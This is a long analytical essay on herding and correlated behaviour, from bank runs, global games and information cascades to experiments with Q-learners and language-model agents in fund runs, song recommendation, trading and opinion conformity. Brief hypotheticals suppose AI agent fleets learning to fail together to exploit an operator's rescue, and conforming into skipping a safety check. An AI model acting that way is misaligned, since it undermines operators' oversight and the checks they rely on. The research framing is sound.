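Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, reach a similar conclusion about borrowing. A bank that funds long-term loans with short-term debt is in trouble if it can't renew the debt. A central bank can help by cutting interest rates, but the cut affects everyone and has costs for the rest of society. The central bank won't do this for one reckless bank, but it has little choice if most banks are in trouble. Short-term borrowing therefore becomes safer for each bank as more of the others do it.

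Here too, the shared exposure builds up before any outside shock. An operator of AI agents could create the same incentive by accident, for example by retiring any single agent that loses its budget but restoring every agent's budget when half the fleet loses theirs. As with shutting down the worst performer, an agent would be safer failing alongside others than alone. To act on this incentive, it would have to foresee the rescue or learn about it from experience. The experiments below include no rescuer, so they don't show whether AI agents would respond to one.

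### Global games and the argument that AI synchronises behaviour

The learning models explain where a group drifts over many rounds. In a run, agents may have only one chance to decide, so each has to reason about what the others will do. If they all know the same facts, reasoning alone doesn't determine the outcome, because "everyone stays" and "everyone leaves" are both consistent. The theory of global games gets a single outcome by assuming that each agent sees the facts slightly differently.

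*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) applies this theory to a mix of human and AI investors. Let s be the share of investors that the financial system can lose before it fails. Each investor runs or stays. Running pays 0. Staying costs c and pays b > c if the system survives.

Suppose each investor sees only a private estimate of s with a small error. An investor whose estimate is close to zero runs regardless of the others. One with a slightly higher estimate expects many others to have estimates close to zero and run, so it runs too, which gives the investor with the next higher estimate a reason to run. Similar reasoning works downwards from investors whose estimates are so high that they stay regardless. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single threshold, below which investors run and above which they stay.

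An investor exactly at the threshold cannot tell where its estimate ranks among the others. Any share of investors running, from 0 to 100%, seems equally likely, so the probability that the system survives is s. Staying is then worth sb − c on average, which is zero at the threshold s* = c/b.

The deposit game's payoffs fit this formula. Compared with leaving, staying gains 1 if things go well and loses 3 if they don't, so c = 3, b = 4 and the threshold is 75%. Investors with these payoffs would bring down a system that could survive 70% of them leaving.

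Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to have several effects, one of which is to make investors' private estimates more accurate. This leaves the threshold where it is but makes behaviour all-or-nothing, since fewer investors misjudge which side of it they are on. As a result, fewer withdraw unnecessarily above the threshold and more join runs below it.

If investors instead rely mainly on the same public number, they don't have to wonder how their own estimate ranks, so the argument for a single threshold no longer holds. Both outcomes become possible again, and the public number can cue everybody to run. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI systems are especially prone to this because they use the same data vendors, overlapping training data and similar designs.

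Speed matters as well. Suppose AI investors always get out when they try, while humans succeed only with probability h, and an investor who fails to get out ends up as if it had stayed. With a share m of AI investors, the threshold becomes

s* = (c/b) × [(1 − m)h + m].

With c/b at 75% and h at 60%, the threshold is 45% if all the investors are human, 60% if half are AI, and 75% if all are AI. Nothing in the formula is specific to AI, so giving the humans faster software would raise the threshold just as much. In this model, human markets are stable partly because people are slow to get out.

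This argument is theoretical, and the investors in its model are already responding to a shock at the start. Danielsson and Uthemann also assume that AI systems have similar information, but don't measure how similar it is. An experiment can test whether AI agents given the same facts would act alike.

### A run on a fund by AI investors

The closest such test is in *Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues. AI agents control withdrawals from a simulated mutual fund with 50 investors. Twenty of the investors never withdraw, and the other 30 each choose whether to redeem their share now or stay.

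Redeeming pays 1. To raise that money, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because its investments are hard to sell quickly. The remaining investors bear the cost. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

2f × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where f, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. Take f = 0.6. An investor who stays gets 1.20 if nobody redeems, 1.00 if 20 others do and about 0.79 if all 29 others do. Redemptions are therefore complements. When f is below 0.5, redeeming is best whatever the others do, and above about 0.77 staying is. In between, everyone redeeming and everyone staying are both equilibria, but everyone does better if all stay.

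Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of investor at 25 values of f from 0.4 to 1. The first was a Q-learner, a trial-and-error program that estimates what each action pays. After each choice, it set its new estimate to 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest payoff. It began by choosing entirely at random and experimented less as training went on. There were 25 training runs of 500,000 episodes each, and a learner experimented about 100,000 times per run.

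The other kind of investor was a language model, DeepSeek's R1. Each of the 30 investors was a separate call to the model with the same prompt, which stated the payoffs. Anand and colleagues set the model's randomness to its minimum and ran three rounds. Each investor made a single decision and had no past rounds to learn from.

| What investors face | Chance events from outside | Q-learners | DeepSeek R1 |
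|---|---|---|---|
| They know f, and the fund always pays | None at a given f | All redeem below f ≈ 0.56 and all stay above it | Investors split between f = 0.5 and 0.77 |
| They know f, but the fund may default | Defaults, which hit everyone who stayed | Most redeem, even at some values of f above 0.77 | Almost no change |
| Each has a private estimate of f, and the fund always pays | A separate error in each estimate | Near the global-games threshold if errors are small, too many redemptions if they are larger | Near the threshold in both cases |

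The first row matters most for correlated behaviour without an outside shock. The value of f varied between training episodes, but the learners kept separate estimates for different values, so the only chance events at a given f were their own experiments. In every run they settled on the same switching point, where an investor would switch if it expected each of the others to choose by coin toss. Anand and colleagues identify this point with risk dominance. That makes sense, because the others were choosing at random early in training.

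A comparison with a single active investor helps isolate the effect of interaction. On its own, a Q-learner switched from redeeming to staying at around f = 0.5. With 30 learners, the switch came at 0.56. At the two tested values in between, 0.525 and 0.55, a learner on its own should stay, but 30 learners all redeem, giving up 5% to 10% of what they could have earned by staying together. The effect is small and the range is narrow, but only the presence of other learners has changed. Yang, cited by Anand and colleagues, found that Q-learners could also set off currency attacks in a two-agent game.

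DeepSeek's investors could work out the payoffs but differed in what they expected one another to do. Anand and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasoning that DeepSeek wrote before each decision. At f = 0.55, the investors that stayed expected the others to choose the outcome that was best for all. Those that redeemed expected the others to choose the safe option, treated them as equally likely to stay or redeem, or considered only the worst case. As f rose, more investors expected the others to choose the best outcome for all. The copies had identical prompts, and tiny numerical differences between calls were enough to produce different decisions.

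Anand and colleagues take this disagreement as evidence that the model wasn't just repeating a solution from its training data. That conclusion seems too strong, since a model could have learned several textbook arguments and be repeating a different one each time. A model's written reasoning may also not be what caused its decision.

Fewer investors redeemed when the prompt called the options "Action A" and "Action B" and didn't mention a fund. Anand and colleagues suspect that mentioning money triggers caution the model acquired in training. Describing the fund in ordinary language, without equations, made no significant difference.

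### Rare losses and the hot stove effect

In the version with default risk, the fund pays out at the full rate with probability f and otherwise pays nothing to those who stayed. The average payoff is the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should behave the same way. DeepSeek's investors did: they compared expected values and correctly worked out how many redemptions would make leaving the better choice.

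The Q-learners developed a strong bias towards redeeming, which Anand and colleagues attribute to the hot stove effect. Denrell and March introduced this term in 2001 for avoiding something after a bad experience and so never finding out that it is usually fine. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned on a hot stove will avoid cold ones too.

Suppose f is 0.8 in the fund and nobody redeems. Staying pays 1.6 on average, and a learner has estimated this accurately. Each default cuts the estimate by a tenth, so five in a row bring it to 0.94, slightly less than the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance that the next five outcomes are all defaults is only 1 in 3,125, but the learner faces this choice thousands of times. Once it prefers to redeem, it stays only when it happens to experiment, and it experiments less over time, so its mistake can last. If a run of good luck made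 the estimate too high instead, the learner would keep staying, and later defaults would correct it.

Redemptions by other investors make this worse. If all 29 others have redeemed, staying is worth 1.05 on average at the same value of f, and a single default pushes an accurate estimate below 1. Each learner that switches to redeeming makes the others more likely to switch.

Anand and colleagues followed learners at f = 0.8 over time. The learners first learned to stay, then drifted back towards redeeming. Those with a higher learning rate, which gives more weight to the latest payoff, turned back sooner, while the slowest learners were still staying when training ended. Learners also stayed more readily when defaults were less severe. When Anand and colleagues let investors recover 0.75 after a default and lowered the normal payout to keep the average unchanged, the point at which learners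 switched to staying fell by about 0.2. They argue that learners who never stopped experimenting would estimate the payoffs more accurately, but they consider this unrealistic because experimenting costs money.

The learners' bias toward redeeming grew stronger even when redeeming was no longer perfectly safe. Anand and colleagues made all the investors active and let the fund run out of cash, so that late redeemers could get nothing. The point at which the learners switched to staying moved from about f = 0.85 to 0.95, because a mass withdrawal hurts everyone who stays but only some of those who redeem.

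Each default is an outside shock that hits every investor who stayed, so defaults are also a common cause of the learners' later choices. A learner that was the fund's only investor could probably also learn to avoid staying. Anand and colleagues tested single investors only in funds without default risk, so their results don't show how much of the mass redemption comes from interaction. The mass redemption differs from tacit collusion among pricing algorithms because collusion earns those algorithms more, while these learners converge on the option that pays them less.

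### Whether language models move together

Every investor knew f, so the fund is an extreme case of the shared information that worries Danielsson and Uthemann. The investors were also copies of a single model reading the same prompt. DeepSeek's investors still didn't all make the same choice in the range with two equilibria, which suggests that shared facts and a shared design aren't enough to synchronise AI agents.

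This counts against a simple version of the argument, but Danielsson and Uthemann could reply that shared information only makes coordinated runs possible. To act together, agents also need a cue about which outcome to expect. DeepSeek's investors knew from the value of f what they would earn in each case, but not what the others would do. A headline about withdrawals or a record of earlier runs might have provided that cue, but the experiment included neither.

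Private information made the language models reason more alike. When each investor saw only its own estimate of f, all 30 in the round that Anand and colleagues examined most closely reasoned that the others would redeem below some threshold. Knowing that estimates differed apparently led the model to the standard global-games solution. In that round, f was 0.55, the estimates could be off by up to 0.05, and 16 of the 30 investors redeemed. Anand and colleagues' formula predicts about 22, so the match in this round was looser than their summary suggests, though one round is weak evidence.

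Investors who follow the same rule can still act differently. In that round, they split almost evenly because their estimates fell on both sides of the threshold. When estimates could be off by only 0.01, nearly all investors switched from redeeming to staying as f moved through a narrow range. This is the all-or-nothing behaviour that Danielsson and Uthemann expect from more accurate information. With larger errors in the estimates, the Q-learners redeemed more on average, but they no longer all did the same thing and instead settled into a lasting split.

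Anand and colleagues also varied the fund's cost of selling assets. Under private information, DeepSeek's investors made more needless redemptions when the cost was higher, about as many as the theory predicts. The Q-learners often redeemed more than predicted. When they had accurate estimates and faced default risk, they redeemed at almost every value of f, so the cost of selling hardly mattered.

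The main results for language models come from one model, in three rounds per condition. A preliminary draft from June 2025, by Anand and colleagues, tested more than one model. When selling costs were high, all the models failed to coordinate over some range of f. When costs were low, they came close to the best outcome, redeeming only when the investments were weak. Disagreement may be common among language models when the stakes of being left behind are high, but this evidence comes from a draft that the final version of the paper replaced.

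The disagreement might not last if the agents played again. Suppose f is 0.6 and 12 of the 30 investors redeem. Those who stayed earn about 1.11, so an investor who redeemed and sees the results has a reason to stay next time. If 24 redeem, those who stayed earn only 0.92 and have a reason to redeem next time. Either way, the group moves towards unanimity, and an accidental difference in the first round decides whether everyone ends up staying or redeeming. Anand and colleagues leave the study of language models that learn from repeated play to future research.

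## Copying what others chose and copying whoever did best

In the fund and the coding project, agents' payoffs depended on matching one another. Agents may also copy one another when each agent's payoff depends only on its own choice, because others' choices can contain useful information.

Suppose a hundred coding agents decide in turn whether to install a new software library. The library is either sound or compromised, with equal probability. Each agent runs its own test, which gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each agent can see what earlier agents decided, but not their test results. An agent gains as much from installing a sound library as it loses from installing a compromised one, and its payoff doesn't depend on what the other agents do.

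### How a cascade starts and how it breaks

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analyse sequences of this kind. The first agent has only its own test to go on, so its choice reveals the result. If the second agent's test agrees with that choice, the second agent chooses the same. If the test disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume the agent follows its own test. Either way, the second agent's choice also reveals its test result.

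Suppose the first two agents both install the library. The third agent can infer that two tests passed, which makes the odds that the library is sound (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1. If its own test fails, the odds drop to about 2.3 to 1, which is still a 70% probability. The third agent therefore installs the library whatever the result of its own test. The fourth agent learns nothing new from this choice, so a cascade begins in which it and every later agent are in the same position as the third and install the library too.

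A lead of two for either option is enough to start one. When the options are level, the next two choices are both right with probability 0.49, both wrong with probability 0.09 and split with probability 0.42. A split makes them level again, so the probability that the cascade settles on the wrong option is

0.09/(0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 15.5%.

Cascades also start quickly. In 58% of cases one has begun after two choices, and in 82% after four.

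An agent that relied on its own test would be wrong 30% of the time, so joining a cascade roughly halves its chance of error. Without copying, about 30 of the 100 agents would be wrong each time, whereas with copying nearly all of them are right in about five cases out of six and nearly all are wrong in the sixth. If the agents had published all 100 test results, the majority would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 times. Banerjee found that following others can be rational for each agent and still inefficient for the group, because agents in a cascade never reveal their results. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), describes this as a complete blockage of learning. A wrong cascade can start without an outside shock, from just two agents whose tests happened to mislead them.

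A cascade rests on the evidence of only two tests, however long it lasts. Suppose 90 agents have installed the library, and then somebody publishes one more test result, which shows that the library failed. This test is no more accurate than the agents' own. The next agent whose own test also fails now has evenly balanced evidence and refuses to install. From then on, choices reveal test results again. The group switches to refusing the library 59% of the time if it is compromised, but only about 5% of the time if it is sound. Bikhchandani and colleagues used cascades to explain why mass behaviour is so fragile. The published test is a small outside shock, but the agents had reached their shared position without one.

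This fragility depends on the agents understanding that most of the earlier choices contain no information. An agent that treated 90 installations as 90 independent passed tests would be almost certain that the library was sound, and one failed test would not change its mind. An AI agent that sees only a running total, such as a download count, could easily make this mistake.

### Language models recommending songs

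The song-recommending agents of Hashemi and colleagues saw such a total. The experiment followed the design of Music Lab, in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts had people choose among 48 unfamiliar songs in parallel online markets (2006). Each of the 13 models had one independent world of 1,440 agents and sixteen worlds of 720 agents with visible counts, for a total of 168,480 agents. In eight of the worlds with visible counts, each agent saw the songs in a random order with their counts ("counts only"). In the other eight, the most recommended songs came first ("ranked list"). The researchers generated new songs so that no model could have learned from its training data which ones were popular.

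To measure how far a world had moved from the agents' independent tastes, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(i) log[p(i)/q(i)],

where p(i) is song i's share of all recommendations in a world with counts and q(i) is its share in the independent world. D is zero when the shares are identical. Suppose a population that liked all 48 songs equally came to spread its recommendations evenly over just 15 of them. With natural logarithms, D would be log(48/15), or about 1.16. The average over the 13 models with a ranked list was 1.19. Every model diverged significantly from its independent world, even with counts only, and ranking the list increased the divergence for 12 of the 13.

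The worlds also diverged from one another. With a ranked list, a song's share differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between two worlds running on the same model, which is large given that the average share is only 2.1%. Between two random halves of the independent world, the average difference was about 0.3 points.

The table shows how well a song's share in the independent world and its share among the first 30 agents predicted its popularity in the worlds with counts. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect prediction. For the first 30 agents, the correlation is with the choices of all later agents.

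| Population | Independent share, counts only | First 30 agents, counts only | Independent share, ranked list | First 30 agents, ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.812 | 0.870 | 0.674 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.533 | 0.844 | 0.389 | 0.963 |
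| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

Copying was most extreme in Gemma 3 4B, a small model. When its agents were shown a ranked list, the later ones reproduced the choices of the first 30 almost perfectly, and the choices the model would have made without the list hardly affected the result.

Popularity could influence an agent twice, first when it picked four titles and again when it decided whether to recommend a song after reading the lyrics. Agents could only recommend songs they had picked, so a song with an early lead also got more chances to extend it. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12 songs instead of four, average divergence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, but the differences between worlds shrank only slightly. When they lowered the temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of a model's output, from 1.0 to 0.7, average divergence rose from 1.62 to 1.75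 among the eight models that don't reason before answering.

Models that reason before answering were less susceptible. With a ranked list, the other models diverged 3.2 times as far on average and were almost twice as unpredictable. Divergence also fell as models scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests, with a rank correlation of −0.85 for ranked lists and −0.55 for counts only. It is hard to tell whether reasoning or general capability makes the difference, because the reasoning models averaged 32 on the index and the others 11. Reasoning may not be enough by itself, since GPT-5 nano, which reasons but scores only 19, was the one reasoning model that diverged further than some of the non-reasoning models when the list was ranked. Reasoning models didn't all ignore the crowd, since DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the songs' popularity in every reasoning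 log.

These results suggest that stronger models will herd less on simple tasks, as Hashemi and colleagues expect. They add that harder tasks, communication between agents or incentives to agree could increase herding. Their agents had no reason to agree and exchanged no messages.

### The comparison with people

Average divergence among the language models was about nine times as high as in Music Lab with counts only, and four times as high with a ranked list. With the ranked list, however, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, and three reasoning models were slightly more predictable than people.

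Populations of people also corrected themselves more than populations of language models did. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's sequence of choices into two halves and compared each half with independent tastes. Among people, the second half agreed better in 15 of 16 worlds, and with counts only, the rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Among the language models, agreement rose in some worlds and fell in others, and with a ranked list the average change was about zero. The model populations might still have corrected themselves if more than 720 agents had chosen.

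The comparison between people and models is loose because their tasks differed. People listened to real songs by unknown bands, chose how many to try and decided which to download. The models read lyrics, had to pick four songs and decided which to recommend. Even without any counts, the models concentrated their choices more than people did. The task could therefore explain some of the models' larger response, and a fair test would give people the same task as the models.

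Hashemi and colleagues think they may have understated how much more the models respond to popularity than people do. People tended to pick songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, while most of the models hardly did. When songs are ranked by popularity, this habit alone would give popular songs an advantage among people. This reasoning assumes that showing counts doesn't also make models favour the top of the list, which the researchers suggest checking by putting the least popular songs first.

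The experiment also differs from the situation that cascade theory describes, because no song was the correct answer and the agents received no private test result of known accuracy. It shows that visible choices can pull a population of models in arbitrary directions, but it does not show how much weight a model would give to the crowd if it had good evidence of its own.

### Language models in a trading game

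Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave language models that kind of evidence, and the models did not herd. The study repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader says whether it would buy, sell or do nothing for each of two possible signals, white and blue. White means that the asset has a 70% chance of being worth 100, and blue means that it has a 70% chance of being worth 0. The computer then picks one trader, draws its signal and carries out its choice. Everyone can see past trades and the new price.

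The price makes this game work differently from the library example. In Avery and Zemsky's 1998 model, which the game uses, a market maker sets the price equal to the asset's expected value given all the trades so far. The price starts at 50 and rises to 84 if the first two traders both buy. A third trader with a blue signal still believes that the asset is worth 70 on average, just as the third coding agent believed that the library was probably sound. But the price is 84, so the trader sells. The sale reveals the trader's signal, so no cascade can start.

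Cipriani and Guarino also tested a version in which the market maker isn't sure that the traders know anything. The market maker puts the chance that there has been news about the asset at 15%, while traders who receive a signal know that there has. The price therefore moves too slowly, and copying can be profitable again. The table shows the situation after two purchases in a row.

| Price rule | Price | Value to a trader with a white signal | Value to a trader with a blue signal | Best action on a blue signal |
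|---|---|---|---|---|
| The price reflects every trade fully | 84 | 93 | 70 | Sell |
| The price moves slowly | 58 | 92 | 69 | Buy |
| The price never moves | 50 | 93 | 70 | Buy |

Hansen and Lee ran the game with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, and averaged the results. When the price fully reflected past trades, the models bought on white and sold on blue in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. When the price moved slowly, the models did so in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%. The models never followed the crowd against their own signal, while the professionals did in about 5% or 6% of decisions, a figure that Hansen and Lee partly had to estimate.

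Hansen and Lee also ran the game with a fixed price of 50, where herding was the best choice in about a third of the decisions. The models still followed their own signals more than 99% of the time, so price changes alone don't explain why they avoided herding.

Their explanations suggest that they mostly ignored what other traders had done. In one case, four traders had bought, one had sold and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that with a blue signal the asset was worth 30, because it had a 30% chance of being worth 100, and decided to sell. Taking the history into account would have put the asset's value at 83.

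Agents can also act alike because they ignore past trades. An agent that values the asset at 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one will sell after either signal once the price passes 70. When the price fully reflected past trades, about 9% of the models' decisions went against the trend regardless of the signal. Several agents that did this would all sell as the price rose, without copying one another.

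The two experiments with language models seem to contradict each other. A likely explanation is that the traders had a clear private signal. They knew exactly how accurate it was and could turn it into a value with one line of arithmetic. The song agents had only vague tastes and 48 options, and the counts were the clearest numbers they had. The age of the models doesn't explain the contradiction, because although Hansen and Lee used models from before mid-2025, the weaker models herded most in the song experiment.

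Another result from Hansen and Lee supports this. They reversed the usual colours, so that red meant good news and green meant bad. Claude 3.5 then traded the wrong way every time. Llama 3 sometimes followed the crowd, apparently because the meaning of its own signal had become less clear. Claude 3.7 was unaffected. But neither study changed the clarity of the private signal while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation remains a guess.

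Operators may not want agents that ignore useful information. When the price moved slowly and Hansen and Lee explained in the prompt when herding was optimal, the models herded in 47% of all decisions, and their average profit per trade rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. Hansen and Lee then simulated long markets in which traders behaved like these coached models. In the median market, the price reached the true value faster than with uncoached models. But in a few markets, a cascade began on a wrong signal and the price ended up almost 100 away from the true value, about the largest error possible. As in the library example, copying improved the typical result but made a rare shared failure possible.

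Many choices that AI agents make, such as which library to install or which source to cite, have no price that rises with demand. These choices lack the protection that Avery and Zemsky identified, so only the agents' own habits can prevent a cascade.

### Copying the best performer

Agents can also copy results. Suppose an agent can choose a sure payment of 1 or a gamble that pays 3 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth only 0.75 on average. The agent sees five peers, all of whom have taken the gamble independently. The chance that at least one of them won is

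1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%.

In about three cases out of four, the best result among the peers is 3, so an agent that copies the best performer takes the gamble. The agent makes this mistake more often when it sees more peers, as the table shows. An agent that looked at the average result would also make mistakes, but with enough peers it would make fewer of them.

| Peers observed | Best result is above 1 | Average result is above 1 |
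|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 76% | 37% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 21% |

The gamble can spread from a few agents to a whole population. In a large population, let each agent look at n others at random every round and copy the choice of whoever earned most. If x is the share of gamblers, the share in the next round is

1 − (1 − x/4)ⁿ + (3x/4)ⁿ.

The first two terms give the chance of seeing at least one winning gambler. The last term covers the case where all n peers gambled and lost, so there is nobody else to copy. When gamblers are rare, their number grows by a factor of about n/4 per round. With four peers or fewer, gambling dies out. With five, it spreads until about 47% of agents are gambling. With ten, it spreads to all of them. Starting from 1%, the share of gamblers passes half in five rounds and 90% in eight. The average payoff falls from 1 to 0.75, even though the options have not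 changed and no agent's payoff depends on another's choice.

In this example each agent draws its own result. The danger is greater if copying an agent means taking the same position in the same asset, because the copiers then win or lose together.

### An experiment with copy trading

On copy-trading platforms such as eToro, customers can set aside money to reproduce another trader's trades automatically and in real time. In *Copy Trading*, Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2018) examined four platforms and found that the most popular 5% of copied traders accounted for between 61% and 93% of all copying relationships, depending on the platform.

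A laboratory experiment in Heidelberg with 176 people tested whether copying leads people to take more risk. Each participant chose one of four assets, all starting at a price of 100, and could sell it at any point in the next 40 periods.

- Asset A stayed at 100.
- Asset B rose by 5% or fell by 4% in each period, with equal probability.
- Asset C rose by 5.5% or fell by 3%, and in each period had a 1% chance of crashing to 50 and staying there.
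- Asset D rose by 10% or fell by 3%, with a 4% chance of crashing to 50 in each period.

Asset D resembles the gamble above. It has just under a 20% chance of getting through all 40 periods without a crash. Held to the end, it is worth about 118 on average, less than B (122) or C (127), but the lucky few make several times their money.

Everyone played two rounds. Before the second round, one group of 80 people received no information about others. Another group of 48 saw a list of what those 80 had chosen and earned in their first round, with the highest earners at the top. A third group, also of 48, saw the same list and could click to copy someone on it. A copier received whatever that person had earned in the second round.

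In the third group, 17 people (35%) copied someone. Twelve of them picked the top earner, and 15 picked someone who had held asset D, the riskiest. Counting these 15, 65% of the group chose or copied D, compared with 32.5% of the group without information. In a separate lottery task at the start, only one of the 48 had taken enough risk for D to be a sensible choice. People who were more cautious in that task were more likely to copy.

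Those percentages overstate the effect somewhat, because the groups already differed by chance in the first round, when they all faced the same conditions. The first-round shares below are calculated from the counts in the *Online Appendix to "Copy trading"* (2019) and the total for all participants.

| Group | Chose D in round 1 | Chose or copied D in round 2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 15% | 32.5% | 17.5 points |
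| Saw the list | 23% | 48% | 25 points |
| Saw the list and could copy | 31% | 65% | 33 points |

Experience alone led people to take more risk. Seeing the list added about 8 points to that increase, and seeing it with the option to copy added about 16. People who chose D themselves also kept it for about 21 periods after seeing the list, compared with 11 without it.

The copiers did well, but only by luck. Most of them had copied the top earner, who unexpectedly switched to the moderate asset B in the second round and made a good profit. The copiers had chosen this person based on one risky success and had no control over what that person did next.

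Observing others can also reduce risk-taking. Apesteguia and colleagues cite a market experiment by Baghestanian, Gortner and van der Weele in which people who could observe other traders held less risky portfolios. One possible reason is that the participants also learned what would have happened in situations that did not occur. This information, which a list of winners leaves out, may have made the safer portfolios look better.

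All of these participants were people. Neither of the experiments with language models above tested whether a model would copy the top earner, because the song agents saw how popular each song was but not how well any agent had done, and the trading agents saw one another's trades but not their profits. Testing this would require a new experiment, which could use the same four assets and the same list.

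An operator can also build this kind of imitation into a fleet without any agent choosing to copy. Suppose a company runs 100 agents and every week gives all of them the settings of the previous week's most profitable one. If ten agents take the gamble that pays 3 with probability 0.25 and the other 90 take the sure 1, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten wins. If one does, all 100 agents gamble the following week. The fleet then never returns to the sure 1, because every agent whose settings could be copied is gambling.

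## Conformity and group size in populations of language models

In the library example, each agent decided only once. Agents that work alongside each other for weeks choose repeatedly, and each choice can respond to what the rest of the group is doing at the time. This repeated exposure can keep a whole population in a state that its members would not choose alone, even if no agent gains by matching the others and the others' choices contain no useful information.

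### The mean-field model

The standard description comes from the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom responds to the average direction of all the others. Physicists call this a mean-field model.

Suppose a large fleet of coding agents decides every day whether to skip a safety check. Let m be the skippers' lead, which is the share of agents that skip minus the share that run the check. It is 1 if everyone skips, −1 if nobody does and 0 if the fleet is evenly split. An agent that sees this lead skips with probability

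½[1 + tanh(βm + h)].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The conformity strength β determines how steeply the probability rises with the lead. The agent's own leaning, h, is negative if it would rather run the check. Equivalently, the odds of skipping are exp[2(βm + h)] to 1.

In a large fleet, chance differences average out and the next day's lead is tanh(βm + h). The fleet therefore stays where it is when

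m = tanh(βm + h).

When β = 1.5 and h = −0.1, an agent facing an evenly split fleet skips the check 45% of the time. The equation has three solutions: m = −0.89 (about 5% of agents skip), m = 0.21 (about 60%) and m = 0.80 (about 90%).

The share of agents that skip the check rises if it starts above the middle solution and falls if it starts below it. If 75% skip on the first day, 79% skip on the second and 82% on the third, and the share eventually reaches 90%. If 55% skip on the first day, the share falls to 52%, then 49%, and eventually 5%. So a fleet can settle at 90% skipping even though each agent would run the check more often than not if it had no majority to follow.

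This requires a β above 1. Below that, an extra point of lead one day produces less than one extra point the next, so a majority that goes against the agents' own leaning can't last. The group only exaggerates what its members prefer. With β = 0.5 and the same h, 40% of agents skip instead of 45%.

### Tipping points and hysteresis

If the operator gradually makes the check faster, h falls. The table shows where the fleet settles at each value of h, depending on where it was before.

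| Leaning h | Skip when the fleet is evenly split | Settled share after a skipping majority | Settled share after a checking majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 95% | 10% |
| 0 | 50% | 93% | 7% |
| −0.1 | 45% | 90% | 5% |
| −0.2 | 40% | 82% | 4% |
| −0.3 | 35% | 3% | 3% |

A fleet that starts with a skipping majority hardly changes at first. At h ≈ −0.21, the upper two solutions merge and disappear, and the share of skippers drops from about 79% to 4%. This is a tipping point. For any β above 1, it lies at

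|h| = β√(1 − 1/β) − artanh√(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh.

Restoring the old check doesn't restore the old behaviour. The fleet keeps running the check until h rises past +0.21, where agents facing an even split would skip 60% of the time. This hysteresis matters when searching for causes, because an event that made skipping attractive for a week could leave most agents skipping for months, with nothing outside the group to explain it any longer.

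A few agents that never change their choice can also switch the majority. Suppose h is −0.1 and 5% of a 100-agent fleet skips. Adding 15 agents that always skip raises the share of skippers among the original agents to only about 21%, but adding 16 raises it to about 91%, and it stays at 90% after the added agents leave.

Chance can do the same in a small group. If each agent makes its first choice independently and has a 45% probability of skipping, a fleet of 20 has about a 6% chance of starting above the dividing line, compared with about 0.1% for a fleet of 100. Larger groups also take longer to leave the skipping state by chance, because every 100 extra agents multiply the expected wait by roughly 4,500.

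The agents' actions may show little correlation within one settled fleet, where each agent decides almost independently from day to day. But if half of the fleets have settled at 90% and half at 5%, the correlation between two agents in the same fleet, measured across all the fleets, is about 0.72.

### Nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models follow this curve. Most populations were 50 copies of one model. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a shuffled list of the others' opinions and chose which of two opinions to support. It had no memory and didn't see its own previous opinion. The 100 pairs of opinions ranged from abortion law to pizza versus pasta.

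The tanh curve fitted almost all combinations of model and opinion pair. (De Marzo and colleagues write it as tanh[β(m + h)], so their h is the one used here divided by β, and the tipping point of 0.21 in the example becomes 0.14.)

One pair of opinions was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Populations of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized model from Google, consistently moved to the first opinion when they started evenly split. When 90% of agents started with the second opinion, nearly all populations stayed with it. Smaller starting majorities for the second opinion led to mixed outcomes. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", populations of the same model returned to renewable energy from every starting point, because the model's leaning toward it was too strong for an opposing majority to last.

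More than 60% of Gemma's opinion pairs had a β and h for which the formula allows a majority to persist against the agents' leaning. The figure was about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the formula on 20 pairs per model, starting each population with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. The formula largely predicted which populations stayed there and which returned to the favoured side.

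They also reproduced hysteresis. When they added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones on the gender question and later removed them, the population kept the stubborn agents' opinion. On the energy question, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. For some other pairs, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the population permanently tipped it.

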